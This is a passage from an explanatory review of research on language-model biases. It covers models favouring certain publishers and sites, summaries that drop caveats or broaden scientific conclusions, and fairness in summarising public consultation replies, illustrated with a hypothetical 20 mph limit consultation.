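SP = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

If a model gives answer A a 50% chance without sources and a 70% chance when a government registry supports A and a social media user supports B, its preference for the registry in that case is 0.2.

Eleven of the 13 models preferred both governments and newspapers to either named individuals or social media users. Overall, governments ranked first and newspapers second. Every model tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference. When the researchers let the models reply that the question had no answer, most models still picked a side more than half the time, although nothing in the tables could settle it. The models that leaned most towards the first option tended to show weaker source preferences,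 so the experiment may underestimate those preferences.

Song and colleagues tested twelve models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, using live web search. The models handled 4,822 requests for products, hotels or academic papers. For each search, they saw the title, web address and an extract of up to ten results, and chose the ones worth showing to the user. Another model, which couldn't see the site names, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers could then compare results from different sites that met the same requirements and had the same position in the list.

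All twelve models favoured some sites and avoided others in each of the three fields, and their preferences were mostly similar. For example, all twelve favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, another general retailer. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones.

The researchers also looked at pairs in which one result met one more requirement than the other, and counted the cases where the model selected only one of the two. When the worse result came from a favoured site and the better one from a site the model avoided, the typical model selected the worse result 68% of the time. That figure fell to 2% when the sites were swapped, and was 19% when both sites were neutral.

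The site names explain only part of the gap. Two results that meet the same listed requirements can still differ in how clearly the extract describes them, and some of the preference remained when the researchers hid every site name. To isolate the effect of the name, they swapped the web addresses but left the titles and extracts unchanged. In all three fields, every model chose the same content more often when it appeared under a favoured site's address. The increase ranged from 19 to 65 percentage points for products and from 9 to 21 for academic papers, which are the closest of the three to news and reference pages. The increase for hotels was smaller, and in three models it could have been due to chance.

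These results make it unlikely that source preferences are limited to small or outdated models. But they don't show how strongly the most capable assistants prefer one newspaper to another. Song and colleagues didn't test a Claude model, and their Gemini model came from Google's lighter Flash line.

### Asking a model which sources it trusts

A simpler method is to ask a model to rate publishers. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta how credible various news sites were. They found that the models could rate most of the sites, but larger models more often declined because they lacked information, while smaller ones gave more incorrect ratings. Declining may be better when a site is obscure, but a search assistant can't decline so easily once the site is among its results.

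Researchers need a standard to compare a rating with before they can call it incorrect. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) used the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check and of NewsGuard, a similar organisation. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt) compared models' ratings of 47 outlets with those of experts and with surveys of people in different political camps. The comparison with surveys can show whose view of the press a model's ratings resemble. If the experts lean one way, a model could agree with them closely and still be far from what half the public thinks.

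Models' ratings of sources are also a poor guide to their behaviour. In the table above, Phi-4 and GPT-4.1-Mini produced an almost perfect ranking of news outlets when asked directly, but their choices between articles were much less one-sided. Schuster and colleagues compared stated and actual preferences in 195 combinations of model and source type. In 139, the stated preference was in the same direction as the actual one but stronger. In 38, the model significantly favoured one kind of source when asked and the opposite kind when it had to resolve a disagreement.

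Small changes in how a question describes the source can matter too. Khan and colleagues found that models often treated a source described as "established in" a given year differently from one described as the equivalent number of "years old".

### How a model could acquire the preference

Models may learn to prefer some publishers from their training text, but apparently not just by learning which names appear near the phrase "journalistic standards". Khan and colleagues searched ten large collections of web text for documents that contained both an outlet's name and that phrase, and the outlets with the most such documents did not rank highest. Fox News had many and ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had few and ranked high.

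This rules out only a crude version of the explanation. Such a search counts a document that praises an outlet's journalistic standards the same as one that says it has none, but a model could learn the difference. The companies also don't publish their training data, so the ten collections are stand-ins for it.

Post-training also matters. Meta's Llama 3.1 assistant and DeepSeek-Llama started from the same base model, but when they chose articles from American, European and Chinese outlets, the spread in preference percentages was 14.6 for Meta's assistant and 0.6 for DeepSeek-Llama. Post-training may have added a preference to Meta's assistant, removed one from DeepSeek-Llama, or changed how readily each model uses what it learned about publishers. This comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

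Song and colleagues showed one way post-training can create a preference. They invented pairs of shops, such as Kelto and Varnis, and trained three small models on 5,000 choices between two products. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to give the better of two answers. The better answer was always the product that met the user's request more fully, regardless of the shop's name. But in one version of the training, the better product carried Kelto's name 80% of the time.

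The researchers then offered the models two equally good products. On average, in 70% to 75% of cases, models from that version chose the shop that had usually carried the better product in their training examples. If the shop had carried the better product in only 20% of the examples, they chose it 25% to 29% of the time, and if the examples were balanced, about half the time. Balanced examples also reduced an existing preference for Amazon. Before training, the models chose it over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress in 54% to 63% of cases, and afterwards in 50% to 52%.

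Raters who reward good answers about health will often reward answers that cite well-known medical journals, because those journals publish much of the best research. The model may then learn to favour the journals' names as well as the research. To prevent this, a developer could balance the names, but would first have to decide which ones should be treated equally.

### What else makes a page convincing

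When a model doesn't know who published a page, it has to judge the page by its text. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) studied this in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, using models now long out of date, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. They collected web pages that gave opposite answers to questions such as whether the sweetener aspartame causes cancer. A model read one paragraph from each side, without the web addresses, and answered yes or no. A paragraph's win rate was the share of these contests in which the model agreed with it.

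The researchers then edited the paragraphs to see what raised the win rate. Adding scientific references or making the text sound more confident had no effect or lowered it slightly. Adding a sentence at the top to tell the reader that the text was about the question raised it considerably, although that sentence contained no evidence. How often a paragraph won had little to do with how convincing the models judged it to be.

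Relevance is a reasonable first filter for a search assistant, but it's easy to fake. A lobbying group's page written around the exact question could be chosen over a careful report whose title uses different words. Later work suggests that models still have trouble with the quality of evidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that a model's confidence did not reflect that its evidence was unreliable, and that incomplete evidence made the model slightly more confident.

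Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim from a less trusted source in the prompt could make a model prefer it to a claim from a more trusted source. A person might make the same mistake, but would probably notice that the second copy added no evidence. Copies are common on the web, so a false casualty figure that several sites took from one post could outweigh the council's table. Extra training on examples of the problem reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% and preserved at least 73% of the original source preferences.

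Models may also favour machine-written text. Schuster and colleagues cite 2024 work by Tan and others that found this preference when two passages disagreed. Khan and colleagues guarded against the possibility by paraphrasing both versions of every abstract by machine, so that no model would compare human text with generated text. If the preference persists in current products, publishers who fill their sites with generated pages would gain an advantage unrelated to accuracy.

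The advantage seems to come from the writing and not from a label naming its author. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate how far they agreed with 4,800 machine-written statements on political and health topics. Without author labels, two of the models agreed slightly more with their own statements than with those of the other models. When told that they had written a statement, three of the four agreed with it less.

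### When a name is good evidence

The councillor can't recount the town's injuries, so it makes sense for an assistant to trust the council's table over an anonymous post with different figures. The council collects the data and has to answer for mistakes. A journal's name can likewise be evidence that specialists have checked a paper, which a reader can't tell from the abstract alone. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the preferences they found are desirable, but in cases like these a model with no such preferences would be worse at its job.

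A shop's name should matter less once the text provides the information that the model was inferring from it. Song and colleagues tested this by adding the same acceptable price to both products. In one small model, the favoured shop's share of choices fell from 88% to 59%, which suggests that the model had mostly been using the name to guess the price. But in the newer and larger Qwen3.5-27B, it fell only from 96% to 94%. A shop's name may still indicate how it handles refunds or fakes, which could justify some preference, but it's hard to believe that this justifies choosing one shop 94% of the time.

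Even an accurate reputation can be unfair in a particular case. The invented shop in the training experiment had offered the better product 80% of the time, and the models favoured it because of that record even when its product was no better. Economists call the similar practice of judging a job applicant by the average of a group statistical discrimination. It is hardest on newcomers, because a local news site that opened last month has no record in the training text, however good its reporting is.

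Germani and Spitale also showed their four models the same statements labelled as the work of "a person from China". Agreement fell in all four, most of all in DeepSeek's own model, which is Chinese. On international politics, that model's agreement was 24 percentage points lower than for unlabelled statements. It gave one argument for Taiwan's independence a score of 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was a person from China, on the grounds that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. This is prejudice in the ordinary sense, because an author's nationality can't make an argument less sound.

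The AllSides test falls between these cases. News outlets differ in how often they get facts wrong, and a model can't verify an event from three articles about it. Preferring outlets with good records is therefore defensible when judging accuracy, provided the records are real and not just a matter of fame. But the prompt also asked which article was well written, informative and unbiased, and the model had the full text of all three. It is hard to justify changing a judgment of the prose because of the publisher's name.

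## What does a model keep when it shortens a text?

A councillor who asks an assistant to cut a 40-page report to one page has chosen the source, but the assistant has to rank its content to decide what to keep. Researchers call the importance of a piece of content in this ranking its salience. In tests on scientific texts, models dropped statistics and study design early as summaries got shorter, but kept the topic even in the shortest ones. Many models also turned results about one group of patients into general claims about a treatment.

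### Reading the ranking from shorter and shorter summaries

A single summary shows what a model kept, but not what it would cut next. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes and colleagues (2025) therefore asked models to summarize the same text in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words. If a model drops the least important content first, whatever remains in the 10-word summary ranks as most important.

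To compare many texts, the researchers needed a list of shared topics. GPT-4o read sample summaries and wrote questions that most texts of the same kind would answer, such as who took part in a study. Software grouped questions with the same meaning, and the researchers merged the remaining duplicates by hand, which left 21 questions for medical trials. A smaller model then answered each question from the full text and split the answer into separate claims. Finally, a program checked whether each summary supported each claim.

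The score of a question t in a summary s is the share of its claims that the summary supports:

f(t, s) = (1/|A_t|) × Σ e(a, s)

Here A_t is the set of claims that answer the question, and |A_t| is the number of claims in it. The formula adds up e(a, s) for each claim a, where e(a, s) is 1 if the summary s supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a council report on a trial of the 20 mph limit answers the question "What happened to injuries?" with six claims:

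- Injuries fell after the limit came in.
- They fell by 12%.
- The council compared the two years before the change with the two years after.
- All the streets were residential.
- Injuries also fell on nearby streets without the limit.
- The fall was small enough to be chance.

The ten-word summary "Injuries fell on streets with the new 20 mph limit" supports one of the six claims, so the question scores 0.17. A 50-word summary that adds the percentage and the years supports three, which raises the score to 0.5. Trienes and colleagues averaged each question's scores over all the texts that answered it.

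The score weights every claim equally, so a reader who sees 0.5 can't tell that the missing half includes the two claims that cast doubt on the first. Questions with long answers also tend to score low, because a dozen claims won't fit into ten words, however important they are. The method works only if a model stays within the length limit and keeps the content of its shorter summaries in its longer ones. The researchers found that the stronger models mostly met both conditions, but results for weaker ones, such as Llama 2, are less reliable.

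### What goes first

The experiment covered 13 models, all now old, from Llama 2 to GPT-4o. They summarised 200 abstracts of medical trials, 185 related-work sections from computational linguistics papers, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts. Trienes and colleagues picked these texts because people seldom summarise them, so the models would have had few examples to imitate.

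In the trial abstracts, the focus of the study and the condition being treated scored high even in ten-word summaries. The study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. Only 26% of the abstracts reported adverse effects, but where they did, the models kept a steady share of that information, so they weren't simply keeping whatever such abstracts usually contain.

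The ranking was stable. The researchers measured whether two summaries included the same claims, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement among five runs of the same model was about 0.80 for trial abstracts and 0.75 for the other texts. Models from one company did not consistently agree more with each other than with a competitor's models, and the newer and larger ones were closer to GPT-4o-mini. A councillor who asks a second assistant for another summary may therefore get one that leaves out much the same claims.

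The researchers also asked the models to rate the importance of each question from 1 to 5. These ratings were a poor guide to the models' summaries. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.33 and was highest for GPT-4o-mini, at 0.56. For limitations in astrophysics papers, the models' average rating was 3.6, with the explanation that limitations are crucial for judging reliability, but the importance inferred from their summaries was 1.1 on the same scale.

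Eighteen experts also rated the questions, three physicians for the trials and five specialists for each of the other kinds of text. The table compares their ratings with summaries by six models (four for meetings) and with a baseline that selected content at random.

| Rank correlation | Experts with each other | Models' summaries with experts | Random summaries with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 0.60 | 0.51 to 0.59 | 0.16 |
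| Medical trials | 0.46 | 0.24 to 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Related work | 0.26 | 0.23 to 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Astrophysics | 0.16 | 0.25 to 0.31 | 0.11 |

Trienes and colleagues conclude that models agree only weakly with people about what a summary needs, with an average agreement of 0.24 over all models and texts. Agreement was worst for the medical trials, where physicians agreed moderately well with each other but the models matched them no better than random selection did. For meetings, though, these four models agreed with the experts almost as much as the experts agreed with each other.

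The physicians and the models differed most on statistical results and recommendations. All three physicians gave statistical results the top rating of 5, but the models' behaviour implied a rating of 2.5. Recommendations that the study's authors drew from their findings averaged 2.0 among the physicians, while the models' behaviour implied 4.6. One physician thought it was the reader's job to decide what follows from a trial. A doctor who relies on a model's summary is likely to get the authors' advice without the numbers needed to judge it.

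The researchers acknowledge that this comparison is limited because the experts rated questions but didn't write summaries. People's summaries may not match their ratings, just as the models' summaries didn't match theirs.

### Conclusions that grow broader

A model can also keep a result but change its scope. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the source abstracts and articles. They looked for three kinds of broadening. The first turns a finding about particular people into a generic, a statement about a whole category without a qualifier such as "some" or "most". An example is "20 mph limits reduce injuries". The second changes the past tense to the present, so that something that happened in a study seems to hold everywhere. The third turns a description into a recommendation.

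One abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide, given weekly at one of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In its summary, Llama 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" and left out the 26 weeks, the doses and the comparison with a placebo.

Two researchers coded every text as having broad or restricted conclusions. A third coded 100 of the texts without knowing which were summaries, and mostly agreed. Of 100 abstracts from leading medical journals, 20 already had a broad conclusion. The table gives the figures for summaries of those abstracts, first with a plain request and then with one that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

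| Summaries with a broad conclusion | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

The request for accuracy backfired in every model that received it except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy might have made it more likely, just as people told not to think of an elephant tend to think of one, but they didn't test this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also wrote broad conclusions in 40% of cases, twice the share in the abstracts, though the difference was not quite statistically significant.

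The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarise 100 full medical articles for which *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, had published summaries by experts. The experts' summaries were about as restrained as the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Odds compare the cases that have a feature with those that lack it, so if 20% of the experts' summaries had been broad, about 55% of the models' would have been, which is less than three times the experts' share.

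This standard is strict: it counts changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" as broadening, which many careful writers do without thinking. But readers seem to notice the difference. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) had 432 people and two chatbots rate differently worded research conclusions on five-point scales. Overall, the raters judged a conclusion in the past tense to apply less widely than the same conclusion as a generic, by about a third of a point.

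Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether each summary went further than its source, not whether the evidence supported each conclusion, so some of the generics may be true. But someone who asks for a summary of a paper wants to know what that paper found, and has no way to tell which of the broader claims its authors would accept.

A likelier explanation for this than lack of space is that models learned to treat broad claims as better ones. Space can't explain much, since "is" is hardly shorter than "was" and turning a finding into a recommendation often takes more words. Peters and colleagues found that ChatGPT-5 rated generics about a point more credible than laypeople did, while psychologists and biomedical researchers rated them slightly lower than laypeople did. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare "XYZ is an effective treatment" 52% of the time when asked how best to report a treatment's moderate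 but statistically significant effect. Among the people, 6% chose that wording and 64% preferred to say that the study suggests the treatment is effective. DeepSeek-V3.1 also mostly chose the cautious wording, even though an earlier DeepSeek model often broadened conclusions in its summaries, so a model's stated preference may again be a poor guide to its behaviour.

The preference could come from post-training, if raters reward answers that sound confident and useful to everyone. Peters and Chin-Yee favour this explanation, and it fits their finding that newer models mostly did worse than older ones. But they had no access to the models' training, so the explanation remains a guess.

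### Models from 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on the models of 2026. The closest study is *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested changes in certainty. Models rewrote single-sentence scientific findings as newspaper reports, and another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain. People disagree a lot about such comparisons, but on a sample of 240 pairs, GPT-5.4-mini's judgements were closer to the average human view than a typical individual's were.

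GPT-5.4 changed how certain the findings sounded in 46% of its rewrites, Claude Opus 4.7 in 56% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70%. Gemini made findings sound more certain about two and a half times as often as less certain, and Claude leaned slightly the same way, but GPT-5.4 made them sound less certain about twice as often as more certain. So not all of these models tended to exaggerate. By the same measure, the certainty differed in 24% of news reports people wrote about the same findings, although those writers had other aims and more context.

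Rewriting a text in a newspaper style is different from summarising it, and the style itself encourages confident wording. Belem and colleagues also had five smaller models paraphrase, simplify and summarise 500 whole abstracts. The certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the claims, and increases were between 3 and 11 times as common as decreases. The researchers regard these results as preliminary because they had not compared the automatic judge's ratings with human ratings on whole documents.

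Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's word choice is. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend keeping it low because setting it to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, but Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of zero made changes in certainty more frequent. The two studies measured different things in different models, so both results may be right, but users can't count on a low temperature to make summaries more faithful in general.

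In tests by Belem and colleagues, telling models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty reduced changes in news rewrites from 64% to 42%. The instruction about certainty made increases and decreases in certainty roughly equal, so the models no longer exaggerated on average. But about 40% of the rewrites still overstated or understated the original's certainty, so a councillor who reads only one summary could still be misled.

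### Where a passage stands in the text

A passage's position can affect whether a model keeps it. Newspapers put the main facts first, so a program that summarises news can do well by copying the opening. *Countering the Effects of Lead Bias in News Summarization* (2019) found that summarisers of the time relied too heavily on the opening and missed important material further down.

Language models also favour the beginning of a text when they summarize it. In *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models* (2023), Ravaut, Sun and colleagues traced pairs of neighbouring words from summaries back to the source. Summaries by people also drew more on the beginning in most of the collections, but the models' summaries drew on the first 20% of the text far more. *Extractive Summarization via ChatGPT for Faithful Summary Generation* (2023) found the same bias in a simpler task,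 in which ChatGPT picked whole sentences from 1,000 news articles. Its choices clustered nearer the start than the best possible selection did, and showing it worked examples increased the bias.

*Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes earlier tests in which models used information best when it was at the beginning or end of a long input, and worst when it was in the middle. If the councillor pastes in the traffic data, the charity's leaflet and the motoring group's survey in that order, the summary could give the leaflet less weight just because it came second. Models varied a good deal, and they were most sensitive to early content when the summary had to be very short. Most of this evidence concerns models from 2023 and 2024, and the effect may be weaker today.

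Position and importance are hard to separate, because writers usually put what they consider important near the front. A model that favours the opening of a council report partly adopts the priorities of the officer who wrote it. That is often reasonable, but limitations tend to come near the end of scientific papers, and a council may put the uncertainty in its casualty figures in an appendix. The simplest test for the effect of position is to reverse the order of the documents and ask again. If the motoring group's survey gains two sentences when it comes first, its position probably affected how much space the model gave it.

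Some caveats are already missing from the text a model is given to shorten. An assistant that can't get past a journal's paywall, for example, may have only the abstract. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) had one model judge how strongly papers stated their main result. In some fields, the model usually rated the result as more strongly stated in the abstract than in the discussion section. A faithful summary of such an abstract would still state the result more strongly than the full paper does.

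### When the caveat is the first thing to go

A caveat changes what the main result means, so it isn't just one more item to rank. If a model cuts the caveat that the fall in injuries could be chance from the council's report, the councillor will believe something the report doesn't support. Cutting the claim that the streets were all residential only leaves the councillor knowing less.

Its absence is also harder to notice. A reader of "Injuries fell on streets with the new 20 mph limit" may well wonder which streets and look it up, but nothing in the sentence prompts them to ask whether injuries fell on the other streets too. Automatic checks can also miss the problem. *SciZoom* (2026), a collection of scientific papers for testing summarisers, compared model-written summaries of the same paper at three lengths and found contradictions in at most 0.4% of cases. But "injuries fell" doesn't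 contradict "injuries fell, perhaps by chance", so a misleading summary can pass such a check.

Each further round of rewriting adds to the risk. When Belem and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrase sentences from radiology reports, 20% sounded more certain than the original after one round and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. Something similar could happen when a council officer summarizes a consultant's report and the committee clerk shortens that summary for the agenda.

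A summary can keep the caveat without getting longer. "Injuries fell after the 20 mph limit, possibly by chance" is also ten words long. It leaves out that the limit was new and that the injuries were on particular streets, but most councillors would accept losing those details to keep the caveat.

### People disagree too

People also disagree about what a summary should keep, so there may be no correct summary for a model to miss. This is a good objection for two of the four kinds of text in Trienes and colleagues' experiment. The astrophysicists' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.16, less than the models' summaries correlated with those ratings. The astrophysicists also gave limitations only 2.3 out of 5, and one of them thought that only people who read the full paper need them. A model that leaves limitations out of an astrophysics summary is therefore largely consistent with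 their ratings.

The objection is much weaker for medical trials. The physicians agreed moderately well overall and were unanimous about the statistics, but the models' summaries did not reflect that agreement. Also, when people disagree, they leave out different things, so a reader who asks two colleagues has a fair chance of hearing about a caveat from one of them. Models tend to agree with each other, and many people use the same few, so asking a second model is less likely to turn up the missing caveat.

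Disagreement about what a summary should include doesn't excuse changing the findings. Two editors can reasonably differ over whether there is room for the dulaglutide trial's doses, but neither could justify adding that the drug is safe if the paper hadn't concluded that. The experts at *NEJM Journal Watch* also had to leave things out, and they kept to the scope of the articles. They set a high standard for comparison, since they write for other doctors and have no product to promote. A model might do no worse than a university press office, because Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 30% of scientific findings were exaggerated by the time they reached the media.

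*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the claim that models now summarise as well as people or better, using both human assessments and checks of the facts. Both are necessary because a reader who hasn't seen the source can judge whether a summary is clear, but can't credit it for keeping a caveat that another summary left out.

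## Whose concerns come first when a model summarises many voices?

A summary of a report by a single author can follow that author's order of importance. A thousand replies to a council consultation have no shared order, because the people who wrote them care about different things. Whoever summarises them, whether an official or a language model, has to decide which concern comes first and how much space each one gets. In tests, models have covered unusual opinions slightly less well than common ones, and one model described the same care needs differently for men and women. Few people would defend a difference based on gender alone, but researchers who measure fairness disagree about how much space an unusual opinion deserves.

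### Agenda-setting and framing

During the 1968 US presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and compared the answers with the news coverage that reached the town. The issues ranked in nearly the same order in both. In their 1972 paper, McCombs and Shaw explained this as agenda-setting, meaning that coverage influences which issues people think are important, even if it doesn't change their opinions on those issues. The match alone couldn't confirm this, since editors may cover what voters already care about. Later experiments, in which researchers edited the news that people watched, supported McCombs and Shaw's explanation.

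Framing is how a writer describes an issue, regardless of how prominent the issue is. A summary that opens with the speed limit's effect on traffic could still describe that effect as "drivers will lose two minutes" or "traffic will be calmer".

It is less certain that language models set agendas in this sense. Studies of fairness in summaries measure what models write, not whether readers then rank the issues differently, so the effect is inferred from newspapers and television. It could be weaker for assistants because they write a new answer for each user, while a newspaper's readers all see the same front page. But different models tend to keep much the same content when they shorten a text, and a developer can change an answer for everyone at once, as xAI appears to have done with Grok's answer about the greatest threat to Western civilisation.

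A consultation summary can matter even if only a few officials read it, because they may decide the policy and can't act on comments they never hear about. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) studied US federal rulemaking, in which agencies publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before finalising it. They used language models to match comments to the provisions they discussed. Agencies had taken up the wording of 11% of the comments matched to provisions they modified, and 26% of those matched to provisions they added.

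### Three ways to divide 100 words

Suppose the council asks residents about the 20 mph limit and gets 1,000 replies, each about one concern. Of these, 620 are about journey times and 300 are about child safety. The other 80 are about access for disabled residents, because the plans include speed humps next to dropped kerbs. The councillor asks an assistant for a 100-word summary.

| Rule | Journey times (620 replies) | Child safety (300) | Disabled access (80) |
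|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional space | 62 words | 30 words | 8 words |
| Equal space | 33 words | 33 words | 33 words |
| Severity or legal duty | No fixed number | No fixed number | No fixed number, but may come first |

A summary can include "Wheelchair users say speed humps block dropped kerbs" in eight words, but it needs more to include which streets are affected or what would solve the problem.

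Proportional space treats each reply as a vote. It assumes that the people who replied are a fair sample of the town, and that the council knows what to count as one reply. Suppose 400 of the replies about journey times are copies of a template from the motoring group. If the council counts the template once, 601 replies remain, and the shares become 37 words for journey times, 50 for child safety and 13 for access. Child safety now gets more space than journey times, although nobody has changed their mind. Spangher and colleagues group near-identical comments for this reason. A single US consultation on internet rules in 2017 drew about 25 million comments, many from mass campaigns. But counting a template once can underrepresent the 400 people who sent it, since they may all sincerely agree with it.

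Equal space gives every concern the same number of words, whoever raised it. This protects small groups, but the result depends on who draws up the list of concerns. If the assistant splits child safety into "crossings near schools" and "cycling to school", there are four concerns with 25 words each, and child safety gets half the summary. Equal space also gives each reply about access nearly eight times as much room as each reply about journey times.

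A rule based on severity ranks concerns by what will happen to people if the council ignores them. A driver may lose two minutes, while a wheelchair user may be unable to cross the street. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to advance equality for disabled people, among others. The Act doesn't set the order of a summary, but a councillor who never learns of the 80 replies can't take them into account. Ranking by severity assumes that somebody can compare harms and that readers will accept the comparison. Another person could reasonably put child safety first, because a child's death is worse than a blocked kerb, even if it's much less likely.

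A summary can combine these rules. It could open with access and say how many replies raised each concern, so that the councillor can disagree with the order. The numbers add only a few words, and without them a reader can't tell whether eight people or 800 raised the first concern.

### Each fairness score builds in a rule

Researchers have to choose a rule before they can score a summary for fairness. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) formally defined two such rules in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*. Let p(v) be the share of the source text that comes from group v, and q(v) the share of the summary that reflects that group. Ratio fairness requires q(v) to equal p(v) for every group. Equal fairness requires q(v) to be 1/r, where r is the number of groups. Users can also set their own target shares, which could be based on severity.

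For their experiments, the researchers chose ratio fairness, on the grounds that a summary should follow the distribution in its source. They counted a summary as unfair if it met this condition for at least one group:

q(v) < 0.8 × p(v)

Suppose the residents' replies are equally long, and the assistant writes 70 words on journey times, 26 on child safety and 4 on access. A fair summary would have at least 6.4 words on access, so this one is unfair. Giving each concern equal space would also be unfair, because journey times would get only 33 words when they need at least 49.6.

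Another of their scores averages the shortfalls:

(1/r) × Σ max(0, p(v) − q(v))

For the summary with 70, 26 and 4 words, the score is (0 + 0.04 + 0.04)/3, or about 0.027. Child safety and access add equally to it, although child safety lost 13% of its proportional space and access lost half.

*Fairness for Whom?* (2021) bases its measure on what readers perceive as fair. People listed the distinct opinions in a text, and the researchers calculated how evenly a summary represented them, using the Gini index that Yang applied to news outlets. If representation is measured by word count, a summary that gives three opinions equal space scores 0, meaning completely even, while one that gives them 62, 30 and 8 words scores 0.36. A perfectly proportional summary therefore looks biased by this measure, even though Zhang and colleagues' measure would rate a perfectly equal one as unfair.

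Summarisers have often done badly by the proportional standard. Dash (2018), in *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*, found that the programs of the time often represented social groups very differently from their share of the posts. Zhang and colleagues tested nine models on tweets, reviews, court hearings and debates, and 74% of GPT-4's summaries of Amazon reviews were unfair. The Amazon test was hard because each set had eight reviews, with ratings from one to five stars, and a summary failed if it underrepresented any rating. Summaries written by people also scored poorly. Adding the definition of fairness to the prompt lowered GPT-3.5's share of unfair summaries only from 51% to 47%.

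*Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation* (2024) applied the proportional standard to political tweets, including sets in which one side had written more of them. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) introduced one score that allows for repetition in the source and another that measures unfairness across many summaries. The second score matters because a slight bias is easy to excuse in one summary of product reviews, but will mislead customers if it always favours the same side. Most of the 13 models tested overrepresented certain groups. In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025) trained models to reduce both kinds of unfairness, and report better results than earlier methods without a loss of quality.

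*REFER* (2025) uses a series of prompts to have a model estimate how common each opinion is, then write a summary, compare it with those estimates and revise it. This should help when a model has misjudged the proportions. It would do little for the 80 residents, because even a proportional summary would give them only eight words.

### Rare opinions among a thousand

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on opinions from the American public. For the study, 4,500 people judged summaries, and their judgements were used to train a small program that estimates, from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents a given opinion. The program's estimates correlated only moderately with human ratings, at about 0.48, but the correlation for the best general-purpose model was about 0.20.

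For two questions, one on tariffs and one on how AI changes people's lives, each model summarised 1,000 opinions. The researchers identified minority opinions in two ways, by asking people whether their view differed from that of most Americans and by using software to find opinions unlike the rest. The models represented both kinds less well than other opinions. For people who saw themselves as a minority, the gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For opinions identified by software, it averaged 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed from the rest by at most 0.002, so the gaps aren't a side effect of comparing a small group with a large one.

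The researchers call this a systematic bias, but even a perfectly proportional summary would probably have such a gap, because it has less room for views that few people hold. One of the unusual opinions came from somebody who uses AI to help brew kombucha, and a summary of 1,000 replies can leave that out without harming anyone. The 80 replies about dropped kerbs are also rare, and a score based on rarity doesn't distinguish them from the kombucha opinion, so somebody still has to read them and judge what is at stake.

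Small groups aren't always the ones that lose space. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) had 13 open models summarise news events, each covered by left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers. They scored the summaries against both the equal and the proportional rule, and found that models consistently underrepresented centrist views and overrepresented partisan ones. The size of this effect is uncertain because the software used to classify the summaries' political leaning may have trouble with plain sentences that any outlet could have printed.

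In the same tests, medium-sized models were often fairer than the largest ones, and prompting for fairness helped some models but not others. The order of the articles made no significant difference, nor did the order of opinions in the deliberation experiment. That is reassuring for a council, which has no good reason to put one resident's reply before another's.

### Government tools that count themes

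The British government has built a tool called Consult to analyse replies to public consultations. It first proposes themes for each question, which officials can edit. A language model then assigns each reply to one or more themes, and a dashboard is meant to show policymakers how often each theme appears. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* puts the cost of analysing about 500 public consultations a year at £20 million, and reports that initial tests suggested Consult would be 400 times cheaper than existing methods.

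Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested the tool on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. They work for the unit that developed it. Six officials checked the themes that Consult had assigned, and the researchers scored each reply as follows:

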